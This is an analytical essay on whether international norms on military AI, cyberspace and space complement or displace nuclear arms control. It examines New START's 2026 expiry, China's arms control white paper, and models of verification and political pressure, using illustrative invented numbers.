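# Do norms on AI, cyber and space complement or replace nuclear arms control?

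## Nuclear arms control, technology norms, and what it means for one to replace the other

Nuclear arms control consists of states agreeing to limit the number, type, deployment or testing of their nuclear weapons, often with some way to verify compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union took it up in the 1960s, and from the 1970s their treaties, and later those between the United States and Russia, limited the world's two largest arsenals. The last of those treaties lapsed in February 2026. Meanwhile, governments have been making promises about how their armed forces will use artificial intelligence, what they will refrain from doing to one another's computer networks, and how they will behave in orbit. These promises are technology norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should use AI, cyber capabilities or space systems, and few of them are legally binding.

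Some scholars and diplomats see the newer promises on AI, cyber and space as a way back to nuclear agreement. Others suspect that governments sign them instead of nuclear agreements. Both could be right about different promises, and they disagree partly because "replace" can mean several largely unrelated things.

### The basic terms

*Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) dates the start of superpower arms control to 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications line between their leaders. The hotline was meant to stop an accident or a misreading from turning into a war, and it did not remove any warheads. It is a standard example of nuclear risk reduction, meaning measures that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals.

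Arms control in the stricter sense came a few years later. Agreements in the 1970s limited the number of offensive ballistic missile launchers each side could have and restrained missile defences. They did not limit deployed warheads, so a government could add warheads to its missiles without exceeding its launcher limit. Only treaties from the 1980s onward required large reductions in deployed weapons.

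Disarmament means reducing arsenals with the aim of eliminating them. The nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most other countries forgo nuclear weapons, made a disarmament commitment in 2000. They gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely, but have not done so. By contrast, states can comply with a limit on launchers and still keep nuclear weapons forever.

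Verification is how one state checks that another keeps its promise. For the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, governments have built a worldwide network of monitoring stations that can detect signs of a nuclear explosion. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but these can't begin until it enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine states. In the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), twelve countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia, say that verification builds trust between the parties and lets them act in time when one of them cheats.

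A norm is looser than any of these. The best-known nuclear norm is the expectation that states will use nuclear weapons only in the most extreme circumstances, which Woolf traces to the 1950s and 1960s. An example for technology is the set of 20 principles on military AI that 35 governments signed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The newspaper Dawn reported that the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Comparable promises in cyber and space concern attacks on civilian computer networks and weapons tests that destroy satellites. Outsiders can photograph a missile silo by satellite, but it is much harder for them to see whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or just approved it.

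"Nuclear measures" is shorthand for arms control, risk reduction and disarmament. These measures overlap somewhat with technology norms. The twelve countries' list of useful risk-reduction measures includes hotlines, notifications and taking weapons off alert, as well as reducing the vulnerabilities that come with disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities. A promise not to hack another country's missile-warning computers would be both a nuclear measure and a technology norm.

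### Where things stood in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, say this left nuclear arsenals without an enforceable constraint for the first time since the 1970s. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, Moscow had offered to keep the limits and Washington had declined to hold talks in the existing circumstances, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The NPT's members ended their review conference in May without an agreed text. In November the Chinese, Russian and American leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced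 no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Meanwhile, China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to about 620 in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The world's usable stockpiles hold some 9,745 warheads, of which the United States and Russia have around 83%. No other country's arsenal is growing faster than China's, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), yet even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. Kroenig and Marine cite a projection of 1,500 by 2035, which assumes a sharp acceleration from roughly 20 warheads added in 2025 to something like 90 or 100 a year. All these figures have also become less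 certain because New START's declarations, which provided official data on the American and Russian arsenals, have ended.

Promises about military AI have multiplied, but support for them has not grown with them. Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced documents in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counts more than 50 endorsements for the first summit document, more than 60 for the second and 40 for the third, which neither the United States nor China endorsed. The host government's list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since reached 45 states, of which three have nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. Governments meeting in Geneva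 in November gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons, but they committed to no binding rules, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Four relations between a norm and a nuclear measure

To find out how a technology norm affects a nuclear measure, one has to compare how likely the measure is in two worlds that differ only in whether governments adopt the norm. The norm could make the measure more likely, make it less likely, or have no effect.

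A norm is a complement if it makes a nuclear measure more likely. Suppose officials from two rival states spend a year negotiating a pledge on military AI. They get to know each other, agree on vocabulary, and set up a working group, which then starts work on advance notice of missile launches. This is roughly the hope at Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, whose project on AI and nuclear weapons explores how nuclear risk reduction might "piggyback on the momentum" behind managing new technologies. A norm is also a complement if it doesn't change the odds of the nuclear measure but makes the measure work better, for example by protecting the satellites that both sides would use to verify it.

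If technology norms have no effect on nuclear arms control, the two are independent. This is plausible. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key obstacles to extending New START, and neither has much to do with AI principles.

A norm is a substitute if it makes a nuclear measure less likely, and the substitution is functional if the norm also achieves what the nuclear measure would have achieved. For example, two states might be considering a nuclear agreement not to interfere with each other's missile-warning satellites. Before they finish, they join a general rule against interfering with any satellite, and both keep it. They may well drop the nuclear agreement, but nobody is worse off because the general rule already protects those satellites.

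Suppose the same two states were also discussing a limit on missile launchers. Their leaders sign the satellite rule at a summit, present it at home and abroad as proof of responsible conduct, and let the launcher talks lapse because they are no longer under pressure to show results. This is displacement, because the satellite rule has taken the political place of the launcher limit while the launchers remain. The norm is the same in both cases, so it makes little sense to ask whether a norm is a substitute without saying which nuclear measure it would replace.

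The fear that other measures will displace nuclear arms control predates the debate about AI. When the twelve countries urged nuclear-armed states to reduce nuclear risks, they also wanted those states to affirm that such efforts are "in no way a substitute for nuclear disarmament". The concern there was that risk reduction, itself a nuclear measure, would crowd out disarmament. With technology norms, the same concern applies to promises that may not mention nuclear weapons at all.

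Timing is poor evidence on any of this. The governments in A Coruña signed their AI principles on 5 February 2026, the very day New START expired, and it would be easy to tell a story in which the one took over from the other. But neither the United States nor Russia endorsed the principles. The two parties to the treaty could hardly have used as cover a pledge that they had not made. (An indirect effect is still possible, if the summit drew other governments' attention away from the treaty, but someone would have to show that.)

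### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two nuclear-armed rivals are discussing a treaty to limit launchers and have a 20% chance of agreeing on it within five years. If they do, the danger of nuclear war falls by 20%. They could also adopt a technology norm, such as a rule for handling accidents that involve AI-guided drones. The norm would prevent some clashes that might escalate, cutting the danger by 5% whether or not they agree on the treaty.

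Without the norm, the treaty's expected benefit is its 20% chance multiplied by its 20% effect, or 4%. The norm may raise that chance to 30%, leave it at 20%, or lower it to 10%.

| Case | Chance of treaty | Expected cut from treaty | Norm's own cut | Total expected cut | Change against no norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 20% | 4% | none | 4% | n/a |
| Norm complements | 30% | 6% | 5% | 11% | +7 |
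| Norm independent | 20% | 4% | 5% | 9% | +5 |
| Norm displaces | 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% | +3 |

The bottom row may come as a surprise. The norm has halved the treaty's chances, which is displacement by any reasonable standard, and expected danger is still lower than it would have been without the norm. The loss is the ten percentage points of probability multiplied by the treaty's 20% effect, or 2%. The norm brings in 5%, so the net gain is about 3%. (Only about, because the table simply adds the two cuts together. If the treaty instead takes its 20% off whatever danger the norm has left, the gain is 2.9%.) In general, a displacing norm lowers expected danger when

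*n* > Δ*p* × *m*

where *n* is the norm's own cut in danger, Δ*p* is the probability it takes away from the nuclear measure, and *m* is the cut the nuclear measure would have brought.

So showing that a norm displaces a nuclear measure, or that the norm is harmless in itself, does not settle whether it was a mistake. If the norm's own effect is 1% and everything else stays the same, displacement leaves the world about 1% worse off. If the norm has no effect of its own, it matters only through the politics, and it could leave the world 2% better or worse off depending on whether it makes the treaty more or less likely. The size of the treaty's effect matters just as much. If the treaty would halve the danger, the same ten-point drop becomes a 5% loss, and the norm, with its original effect, only breaks even.

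"Better than no norm" is also a low standard. If the rivals had adopted the norm without hurting the treaty, they would be in the third row of the table, with an expected cut of 9% instead of 7%. Someone who objects to displacement may not object to the norm itself, only to losing those 2 percentage points.

The example also shows why it is hard to tell from the record which of the three cases applies. The treaty will probably fail in all of them: seven times in ten if the norm helps (complementarity), eight if it makes no difference, and nine if it hurts (displacement). An observer who began by thinking the three cases equally likely, and then watched the talks collapse, should raise the probability of displacement only from 33% to about 38%. Success would be stronger evidence, since it is three times as likely under complementarity as under displacement, but there has been little success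 to observe. Evidence about how the norm affected the talks, such as who negotiated what and what they traded away, is more useful than the fact that the talks failed.

The calculation assumes that states keep the norm, but a norm without verification may be worth less than the full 5%. It considers only one treaty, although a norm could help one nuclear measure and hurt another. It also omits what is gradually lost when states stop negotiating, such as experienced inspectors, shared data, and other countries' willingness to keep forgoing nuclear weapons while the nuclear-armed states do nothing about theirs.

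The largest omission is probably time. Suppose governments forget the norm after five years, whereas a treaty would last twenty. The norm then provides a benefit of 5 percentage points a year for five years, or 25 in total. The lost chance of a treaty removes 2 points a year for twenty years, or 40 in total, so the net gain becomes a net loss. Ignoring time can also overstate the loss. If the norm only delays the treaty from the fourth year to the seventh, a five-year count would record the treaty as lost, although most of its benefit is still to come.

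## China's case for widening arms control to AI, cyberspace and space

Many of the disagreements over technology norms center on China, which wants international rules for military AI, cyberspace and outer space but refuses to negotiate limits on its own warheads. Beijing explains its position most fully in a white paper published in November 2025, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) compares it with China's two earlier white papers on arms control, from 1995 and 2005. All three pledge that China will never use nuclear weapons first and will keep its nuclear force small. The 2005 paper had a section on outer space, but only the new one has a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI.

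### What Beijing asks for

The chapter opens with China's position that the United Nations should write the rules, with every country taking part and developing countries getting more of a say. In China's view, codes of conduct from "certain country blocs" can't replace rules that everyone has accepted.

China's request is most specific on space, where it wants a legally binding treaty. In 2008, China and Russia submitted a draft to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that decides by consensus. The draft would ban states from placing weapons in outer space and from threatening or using force against objects there. They updated it in 2014, but it has not become a treaty. China also helped set up UN expert groups on the subject in 2017 and 2022.

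China bases its position on cyberspace on "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state has the right to govern the networks, data and online activity on its own territory. With Russia and others, it submitted a code of conduct to the UN General Assembly in 2011. It now promises to observe the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour in full and also wants new global rules, though it is wary of applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace. It defines cyber threats more broadly than most arms controllers would want, including disinformation and efforts to "instigate color revolutions" as well as attacks on infrastructure. An agreement on China's terms would therefore cover much that has nothing to do with weapons.

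On military AI, China wants people to bear ultimate responsibility and "all relevant weapons systems" to stay under human control. It supports an international framework open to all states and takes part in the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, but it offers no treaty text on military AI. It also complains that technology barriers keep countries from developing AI for peaceful purposes.

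The word "nuclear" does not appear in this chapter. The government makes the connection much earlier, where it lists missile defence alongside space, cyberspace and AI as developments that are changing the balance between offence and defence. So Beijing holds that these technologies affect nuclear stability, but the rules it proposes for them leave nuclear weapons out. Understanding how this view fits with the proposed rules requires looking at China's nuclear policy and at what Chinese scholars have written about it.

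### Why China won't discuss numbers

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use them, or threaten to, against countries that have none. In 1994 it proposed a treaty in which the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT would make the no-first-use promise to one another, and it raised the idea again in 2024. The promise affects how many weapons China needs, because a state that only means to retaliate needs enough weapons left after an attack to hit back. China says it keeps its arsenal at "the minimum level required for national security".

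China wants the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to go first, with "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable and legally binding. The other nuclear-weapon states would join negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but China does not say how far the American and Russian arsenals would have to fall first.

China argues that transparency about intentions and policies matters most, and that each state should decide for itself what else to disclose. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, takes this as a refusal to reveal what China's weapons can do and where they are. The reasoning is that secrecy protects the weaker side. If one country has thousands of warheads and the other a few hundred, exchanging detailed data could help the first plan a disarming strike. The data would help the second much less, because it could not carry out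 such a strike.

Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces these positions to history in *Keeping Pace with the Times*. Wu argues that standard arms control theory grew out of the American-Soviet rivalry and fits China badly. Washington and Moscow each worried that the other might strike first out of fear of being struck, so both could benefit from hotlines and launch notifications. China instead faced threats from stronger states. In a shorter version of the argument, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu cites American nuclear threats during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet nuclear threat in 1969.

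China's first encounter with arms control came in 1963, the year before its first nuclear test, when Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring it into a treaty limiting such tests. Rust (2025) recounts in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* that the Chinese government called the treaty a "big fraud". By the time China signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, the United States had conducted 1,050 tests to China's 45, by Wu's count. The Chinese government now presents its low total as proof of restraint, while Wu argues that the ban held Chinese warhead design at a low technical level. Both can be true, and in either case the history helps explain why Chinese officials came to regard arms control as something that strong states impose once they have what they need. Ever since, they have put building up their forces ahead of reassuring rivals,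 and have kept a high level of secrecy.

Wu defends only some of this. He thinks limits on capabilities are unrealistic while China's forces fall so far short of the other two countries'. But he wants Beijing to change its mind about risk-reduction measures, such as launch notifications, as its arsenal grows. He says Chinese strategists must first believe that their weapons could survive a first strike, and he asks Washington to help by accepting mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side acknowledges the other could retaliate.

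Officials in Beijing have added a political condition. According to *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024), they say China and the United States should stabilise their relationship before they take on nuclear issues. American officials tend to want guardrails first and better relations later. The white paper criticises that approach, describing governments that create crises and then call for nuclear risk reduction as "hypocritical".

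### Missile defence, satellites and hacking as nuclear questions

If a nuclear force exists only to retaliate, anything that might stop the retaliation is a nuclear matter. Suppose a country has *N* warheads that can reach its enemy. The enemy's first strike destroys a share *k* of them, and its missile defences then stop another *d*. The number that arrive is

*N* × (1 − *k*) − *d*

A missile defence that hardly matters to Russia could matter a great deal to China, which has far fewer warheads. If a country has 200 warheads, a strike destroys 90% of them and the defence stops 15 of the remaining 20, five get through. If the country has 1,500 warheads, the same strike and defence let 135 through. These numbers are all invented, and real defences do not stop a fixed number of warheads.

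The formula also shows that a "minimum" force can vary widely in size. If China's leaders think five arriving warheads are enough to deter an attack, they need 200 in this example. If better reconnaissance lets the enemy destroy 95% of them, they need 400. If missile defence improves instead and can stop 45, they need 500, and if both happen they need 1,000. These inputs are invented and don't come from forecasts of China's arsenal. Beijing could call each of these forces minimal in good faith, but it could also use the word for a force it had built for other reasons, and outsiders who don't know its assumptions could not tell the difference.

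*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025) explains which developments worry Chinese strategists. In space, Jiang, who studies emerging technologies at Fudan University in Shanghai, focuses mostly on Starlink, a network of communications satellites run by the American company SpaceX. SpaceX plans about 40,000 of these satellites, while China has fewer than 1,000 satellites of all kinds in orbit. Jiang fears that Starlink satellites could carry interceptors, lasers or jammers as part of Golden Dome, the missile defence system that the Trump administration is developing. That would raise *d* in the formula. This is conjecture, and Jiang cites no plan to equip the satellites that way.

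The other worry about Starlink is its use in conventional war. It gave Ukraine communications in wartime, and Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, reports growing concern in China that it could do the same in a conflict over Taiwan. In the white paper, China objects to the use of commercial space activities "to intervene in other countries' armed ...". The paper does not name Starlink, but Jiang interprets the passage as a response to it. This concern is more about whether China would win a conventional war than whether its missiles would reach their targets, though Chinese writers do not always distinguish between the two concerns.

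Cyber operations mainly affect *k*, the share of the force that is lost before launch. American planners have worked for years on stopping missiles "left of launch", or before they take off, for instance by hacking them or cutting them off from their commanders. American cyber forces also operate inside foreign networks as a matter of doctrine. They describe this as defence, but Chinese strategists fear that the same access could be used for an attack. Officers who found an intruder in a military network during a crisis would have little time to work out who was responsible or why, and they might mistake intelligence gathering for an attempt to disable their nuclear forces. Each government accuses the other of large hacking campaigns, so neither is likely to assume the less threatening explanation.

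AI could raise both *k* and *d*. Software that searches satellite images might find mobile launchers that human analysts would miss, and missile defence software might get better at telling warheads from decoys. Jiang grants that AI could also help the defender by speeding up warning and making command systems more resilient.

These fears extend beyond academics. Carnegie Endowment (2020) described American missile defence as the strongest external driver of China's nuclear modernisation, and the white paper mentions Golden Dome by name. But two facts suggest that China is not close to losing its ability to retaliate. It keeps launchers in tunnels across vast mountain ranges, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider it impossible for any attacker to destroy them all. Missiles and decoys are also much cheaper than the defences needed to stop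 them, according to experts whom Rust cites. Wu describes a concern about whether the arsenal will still be survivable as American capabilities improve, which seems the most defensible version of the fear. This concern is also hard to satisfy, because no American government can promise what its successors will build.

### What the white paper leaves out

The white paper has nothing on how many nuclear weapons China has, how many it plans to build, or how many it would consider enough. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, adds that it contains no ceilings, no way for others to verify China's forces and no route into two- or three-way reduction talks, and warns that progress on technology issues could substitute for nuclear risk reduction. Beijing does want verification of the cuts it expects from the largest nuclear powers, and of a treaty to end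 production of plutonium and enriched uranium for warheads. That treaty would bind China too, but China will negotiate it only in the Conference on Disarmament, where a single member can hold up negotiations.

The government also does not mention the three fields of missile silos it has been building in the northern deserts since 2020. Kristensen and his co-authors count 320 silos there and another 30 under construction elsewhere. They reach the current estimate of about 620 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of these silos with missiles, but the commercial satellite images that Kristensen and his co-authors examined show no widespread loading. Kristensen and Korda estimate that at most 34 Chinese warheads were deployed in January 2026. The rest were probably stored separately from their missiles.

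The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. To get there, China would have to add 75 to 95 a year, four or five times the pace of 2025, depending on whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2030. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the stockpile in the low 200s. The Pentagon has also left its projection of 1,500 by 2035 out of its reports since 2023. But this time anyone can see the silos in satellite images, and China probably already has enough fissile material for about 1,000 warheads, though it would have to produce more to go far beyond that.

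### The American objection and the Chinese reply

The United States responded to the white paper the day after New START expired. In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, reproduced in DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, the under secretary of state for arms control called the white paper "insufficient". He did not discuss its proposals on AI or cyberspace. He objected that China's arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls", and that Beijing had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand it. He concluded that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense.

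He also accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The test-ban organisation's sensors detected two very small seismic events near the Chinese test site that day, but the signals were too weak for the organisation to determine the cause with confidence. Norwegian seismologists could not rule out a small earthquake.

Later in February, China's ambassador, Shen Jian, replied at the same conference that China's arsenal was "not in the same league" as the largest ones, and that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks (AFP, *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*, 2026).

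This is a strong reply on the question of ceilings. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. A new treaty that gave China the same limit would permit an enormous Chinese build-up, which Washington presumably does not want. A treaty that froze all three arsenals at their current size would require China to accept permanent inferiority at a time when it fears that American missile defences are improving. A treaty could instead set unequal limits that change over time, or limit Chinese warheads in exchange for limits on American interceptors, but neither government has proposed either arrangement.

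The reply works less well on transparency. Having a smaller arsenal is a reason to hide where the weapons are, but less clearly a reason to hide how many there are or at what size the build-up will stop. Britain has a smaller arsenal than China and publishes an upper limit of 260 warheads, though it stopped disclosing its actual numbers in 2021. Publishing a limit is easier for Britain because its missiles are on submarines, which are hard to find whatever the government announces. A Chinese limit would not reveal any locations either, but it would commit Beijing to a number before it knows what Golden Dome can do. That may be the real difficulty for a government focused on surviving a first strike.

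## The case that technology norms displace nuclear measures

China is willing to discuss AI, cyberspace and space but not its own warheads. In a February 2026 brief for the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation in Tokyo, Mokry calls the result a "bifurcated" arms control landscape. Mokry wants governments and campaigners in East Asia to ensure that progress on AI, cyberspace and space doesn't substitute for progress on nuclear risk.

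Mokry is warning about something that might happen. He names no nuclear negotiation that stalled because diplomats were busy with AI, and no nuclear proposal that China dropped because it had a space treaty to offer. Elsewhere in the brief is the milder worry that technology rules might develop "in parallel to, rather than in support of" disarmament. Rules that developed independently would not hinder nuclear arms control. If Beijing would have refused to discuss numbers of nuclear weapons anyway, its interest in AI rules does not set back nuclear talks.

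The case for displacement must explain how a promise about AI makes a government less likely to make one about warheads. Four mechanisms seem plausible. Technology norms could use up diplomats' time, earn governments credit that would otherwise require nuclear concessions, move talks to forums without inspectors, or change what counts as success. Mokry touches on the first, saying that the new domains shift attention away from reductions and verification, but does not develop it.

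### Diplomats' time

Few officials know how to negotiate a nuclear treaty, and learning takes years. If a foreign ministry moves some of them to a new UN process on military AI, the rest can probably keep existing talks going, but they will have less time to draft proposals or train successors. When a rival government later shows interest in a treaty, the ministry may have nobody left who can write inspection rules.

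*New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) gives this case some support. Albertson helped negotiate New START and is now deputy director of a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Albertson says that much of the arms control community's practical knowledge has vanished, and that the community spent fifteen years looking for agreements that would reduce numbers further, cover emerging threats and include more countries, while "time has run out" for many of the agreements it already had.

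Only one of those three searches was about new technology, though. The other two were for more ambitious versions of what arms controllers had always done, and Albertson also puts much of the blame on Moscow and Beijing. Better evidence of displacement would be, for example, staff lists showing that officials had moved from nuclear to AI work, or calendars showing that a ministry had postponed nuclear talks because its delegation was at an AI summit.

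This mechanism does not fit the most recent opportunity, which needed hardly any staff. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification, according to *What comes after New START?* from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, so Washington could have accepted it with a short statement. Donald Trump had expressed interest, but his administration never took it up. Leaders also had time to discuss nuclear weapons. The subject was on the agenda when the three presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen in November 2026, apparently because Trump insisted, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

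A shortage of negotiators probably matters more for future arms control. Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, stresses the confidence and connections that officials built through regular talks. If governments decide they want a treaty, they will have to rebuild these first, which will take longer if their experts have moved on to other work.

### Credit for an easy promise

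Allies, countries without nuclear weapons and domestic voters put some pressure on nuclear-armed governments to restrain themselves. These governments can relieve the pressure with a promise that demands little of them. They then have less to gain from a more demanding promise, which would be just as burdensome as before.

An example with invented numbers shows when an AI pledge could displace a launcher limit. Suppose pressure on a government causes it 10 units of political discomfort. A launcher limit would end the pressure, but its drawbacks, lost military freedom and domestic opposition, amount to 8 units, so the government signs. If the government had already signed an AI pledge that satisfied some of its critics and cut the pressure to 6, the drawbacks of the launcher limit would outweigh the relief, and it would not sign.

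But the pledge changes the decision only if the pressure starts out between 8 and 12. Below 8, the government would not have signed the limit even without the pledge, and above 12, enough pressure remains after the pledge that it still signs. This kind of displacement therefore requires a government that was close to accepting a nuclear limit, and it is hard to name one in 2026.

Confirming the mechanism would require a government that answers questions about its warheads by pointing to its conduct on AI, and critics who then drop the matter. China's white paper on arms control might be an attempt at such an answer. But the American response ignored the AI proposals and criticized the lack of numbers, so China gained no credit from the government it would have to negotiate with.

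China may have earned some credit with other countries. Mokry notes that China ties arms control to fairness and access to technology, which appeals to countries that consider the existing rules unequal. This could make it harder to build a consensus for transparency and verification, Mokry adds. This is the most plausible version of the credit mechanism, because it works through third countries and does not depend on impressing Washington. The objection is that those countries weren't pressing hard to begin with. Albertson complains that allied and nonaligned states have shown little willingness to push Moscow and Beijing into talks. If so, the pressure was already below 8.

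The Arms Control Association calls the dialogue on nuclear risks planned in the Shenzhen declaration "useful but woefully insufficient". The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have had such a dialogue for years without tangible results. This suggests that leaders like easy promises, but because the promise was about nuclear weapons, it is weak evidence that promises on AI do any particular harm.

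### Talks without inspectors

Anyone can endorse the principles from an AI summit, and nobody checks for compliance. A government that dislikes inspections therefore has reason to prefer such forums. Requests for inspectors may come to look unreasonable if that government can move nuclear questions there, or if other governments come to see unverified agreements as normal in arms control.

The difference is partly technical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements. Inspectors once measured neutrons from the warheads of Soviet missiles to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has an instrument that shows in advance what harm a military AI system might do.

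States have seldom agreed to inspections of any weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because monitoring reveals more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where the base's defences are, and might pass this on to people planning an attack. Most theories instead hold that states don't trust each other not to cheat, but Coe and Vaynman reply that enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary.

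They model one state that might arm and another that wants to stop it. In slightly simplified notation, the first state will keep a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *c*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs *c* and has a probability λ of producing the weapon in each period. Getting the weapon would be worth *G* compared with being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the cheating state stands to lose. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. That other state ends the reward if the effort succeeds, since everyone then sees the weapon, or if the effort fails but monitoring detects it, which happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ makes later gains and losses count for slightly less.

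Suppose δ is close to 1, λ is 10%, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *c* is 1 (all invented values). Monitoring then has to catch an unsuccessful effort at least 39% of the time. If the weapon is worth 150, the figure rises to 67%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum, the security requirement. Past some level, monitoring gives the other state such a military advantage that it would sooner attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If this happens at 50%, the two states can make a deal in the first case, with monitoring somewhere between 39% and 50%. In the second they can't make one at all, even though both would be better off with it. (In the full model, a more valuable weapon also lowers the maximum, which makes matters worse.)

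Iraq before the 2003 war is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and Washington concluded that it had something to hide. Iraq was mostly hiding information about Saddam Hussein's security. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who investigated one would learn about the other. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow the regime at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

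The theory generalizes the argument about secrecy and survival in China's case. It may also explain why unverified promises come first. States can agree without inspectors to limit things that others can count from outside, such as warships, or missile silos now that satellites can photograph them. They can also agree to almost anything too loose to tempt them to cheat. A serious limit on cyber weapons fits neither description. Coe and Vaynman say it should be harder to reach without inspections than a limit on warships, because cyber weapons are not large objects and look much like civilian technology. When governments agree on AI or cyber principles before they agree on launchers, it is probably because the principles don't limit much.

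That is unflattering to the principles, but it also weakens the case for displacement. States' reluctance to reveal military information explains both why nuclear inspections fail and why principles that reveal nothing succeed, so neither result has to cause the other. Similarly, between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but went on competing in aircraft and armies. British records indicate that ministers did not want inspectors to see how little was in their military stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". This suggests that something other than the naval treaties held back broader disarmament.

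Evidence for this third mechanism would be a government that used to accept inspections and now refuses them on the ground that nobody asks for them on AI. A milder sign would be governments moving nuclear issues from bilateral talks into wider ones. The Arms Control Association raises a similar concern within nuclear diplomacy in *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*, which says that talks among the five NPT nuclear powers should not be allowed to substitute for American talks with Russia and with China. Even perfect monitoring is of no use if governments don't want a deal, so an earlier question is why rivals would negotiate at all, which Weisiger (2024) raises in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*.

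### What New START did, and when it stopped

New START is an example of what a technology norm would have to replace to serve the same purpose as a nuclear treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists the treaty's provisions, and the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) gives several of the dates.

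| Provision | What it required | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings | At most 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 5 February 2026, when the treaty expired |
| Inspections | Up to 18 a year by each side | Both sides paused them in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume in August 2022 |
| Joint commission | At least two meetings a year | Russia called off the November 2022 session and would not reschedule it |
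| Data exchange | A full database every March and September | Neither side sent its March 2023 update |
| Notifications | Messages about the movement and status of missiles, launchers and bombers | Russia stopped on 28 February 2023, the United States on 1 June 2023 |
| Flight-test data | Recordings from up to five missile tests a year on each side | The United States said on 1 June 2023 that it would send none, since the commission was not meeting to agree on the number |

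By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in a law journal. That is nearly six notifications a day for twelve years. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, for example, which helped American satellites follow it.

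Inspectors could arrive at a missile base at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. This is the kind of compromise that Coe and Vaynman's theory requires, because it revealed the number of warheads and kept their design secret.

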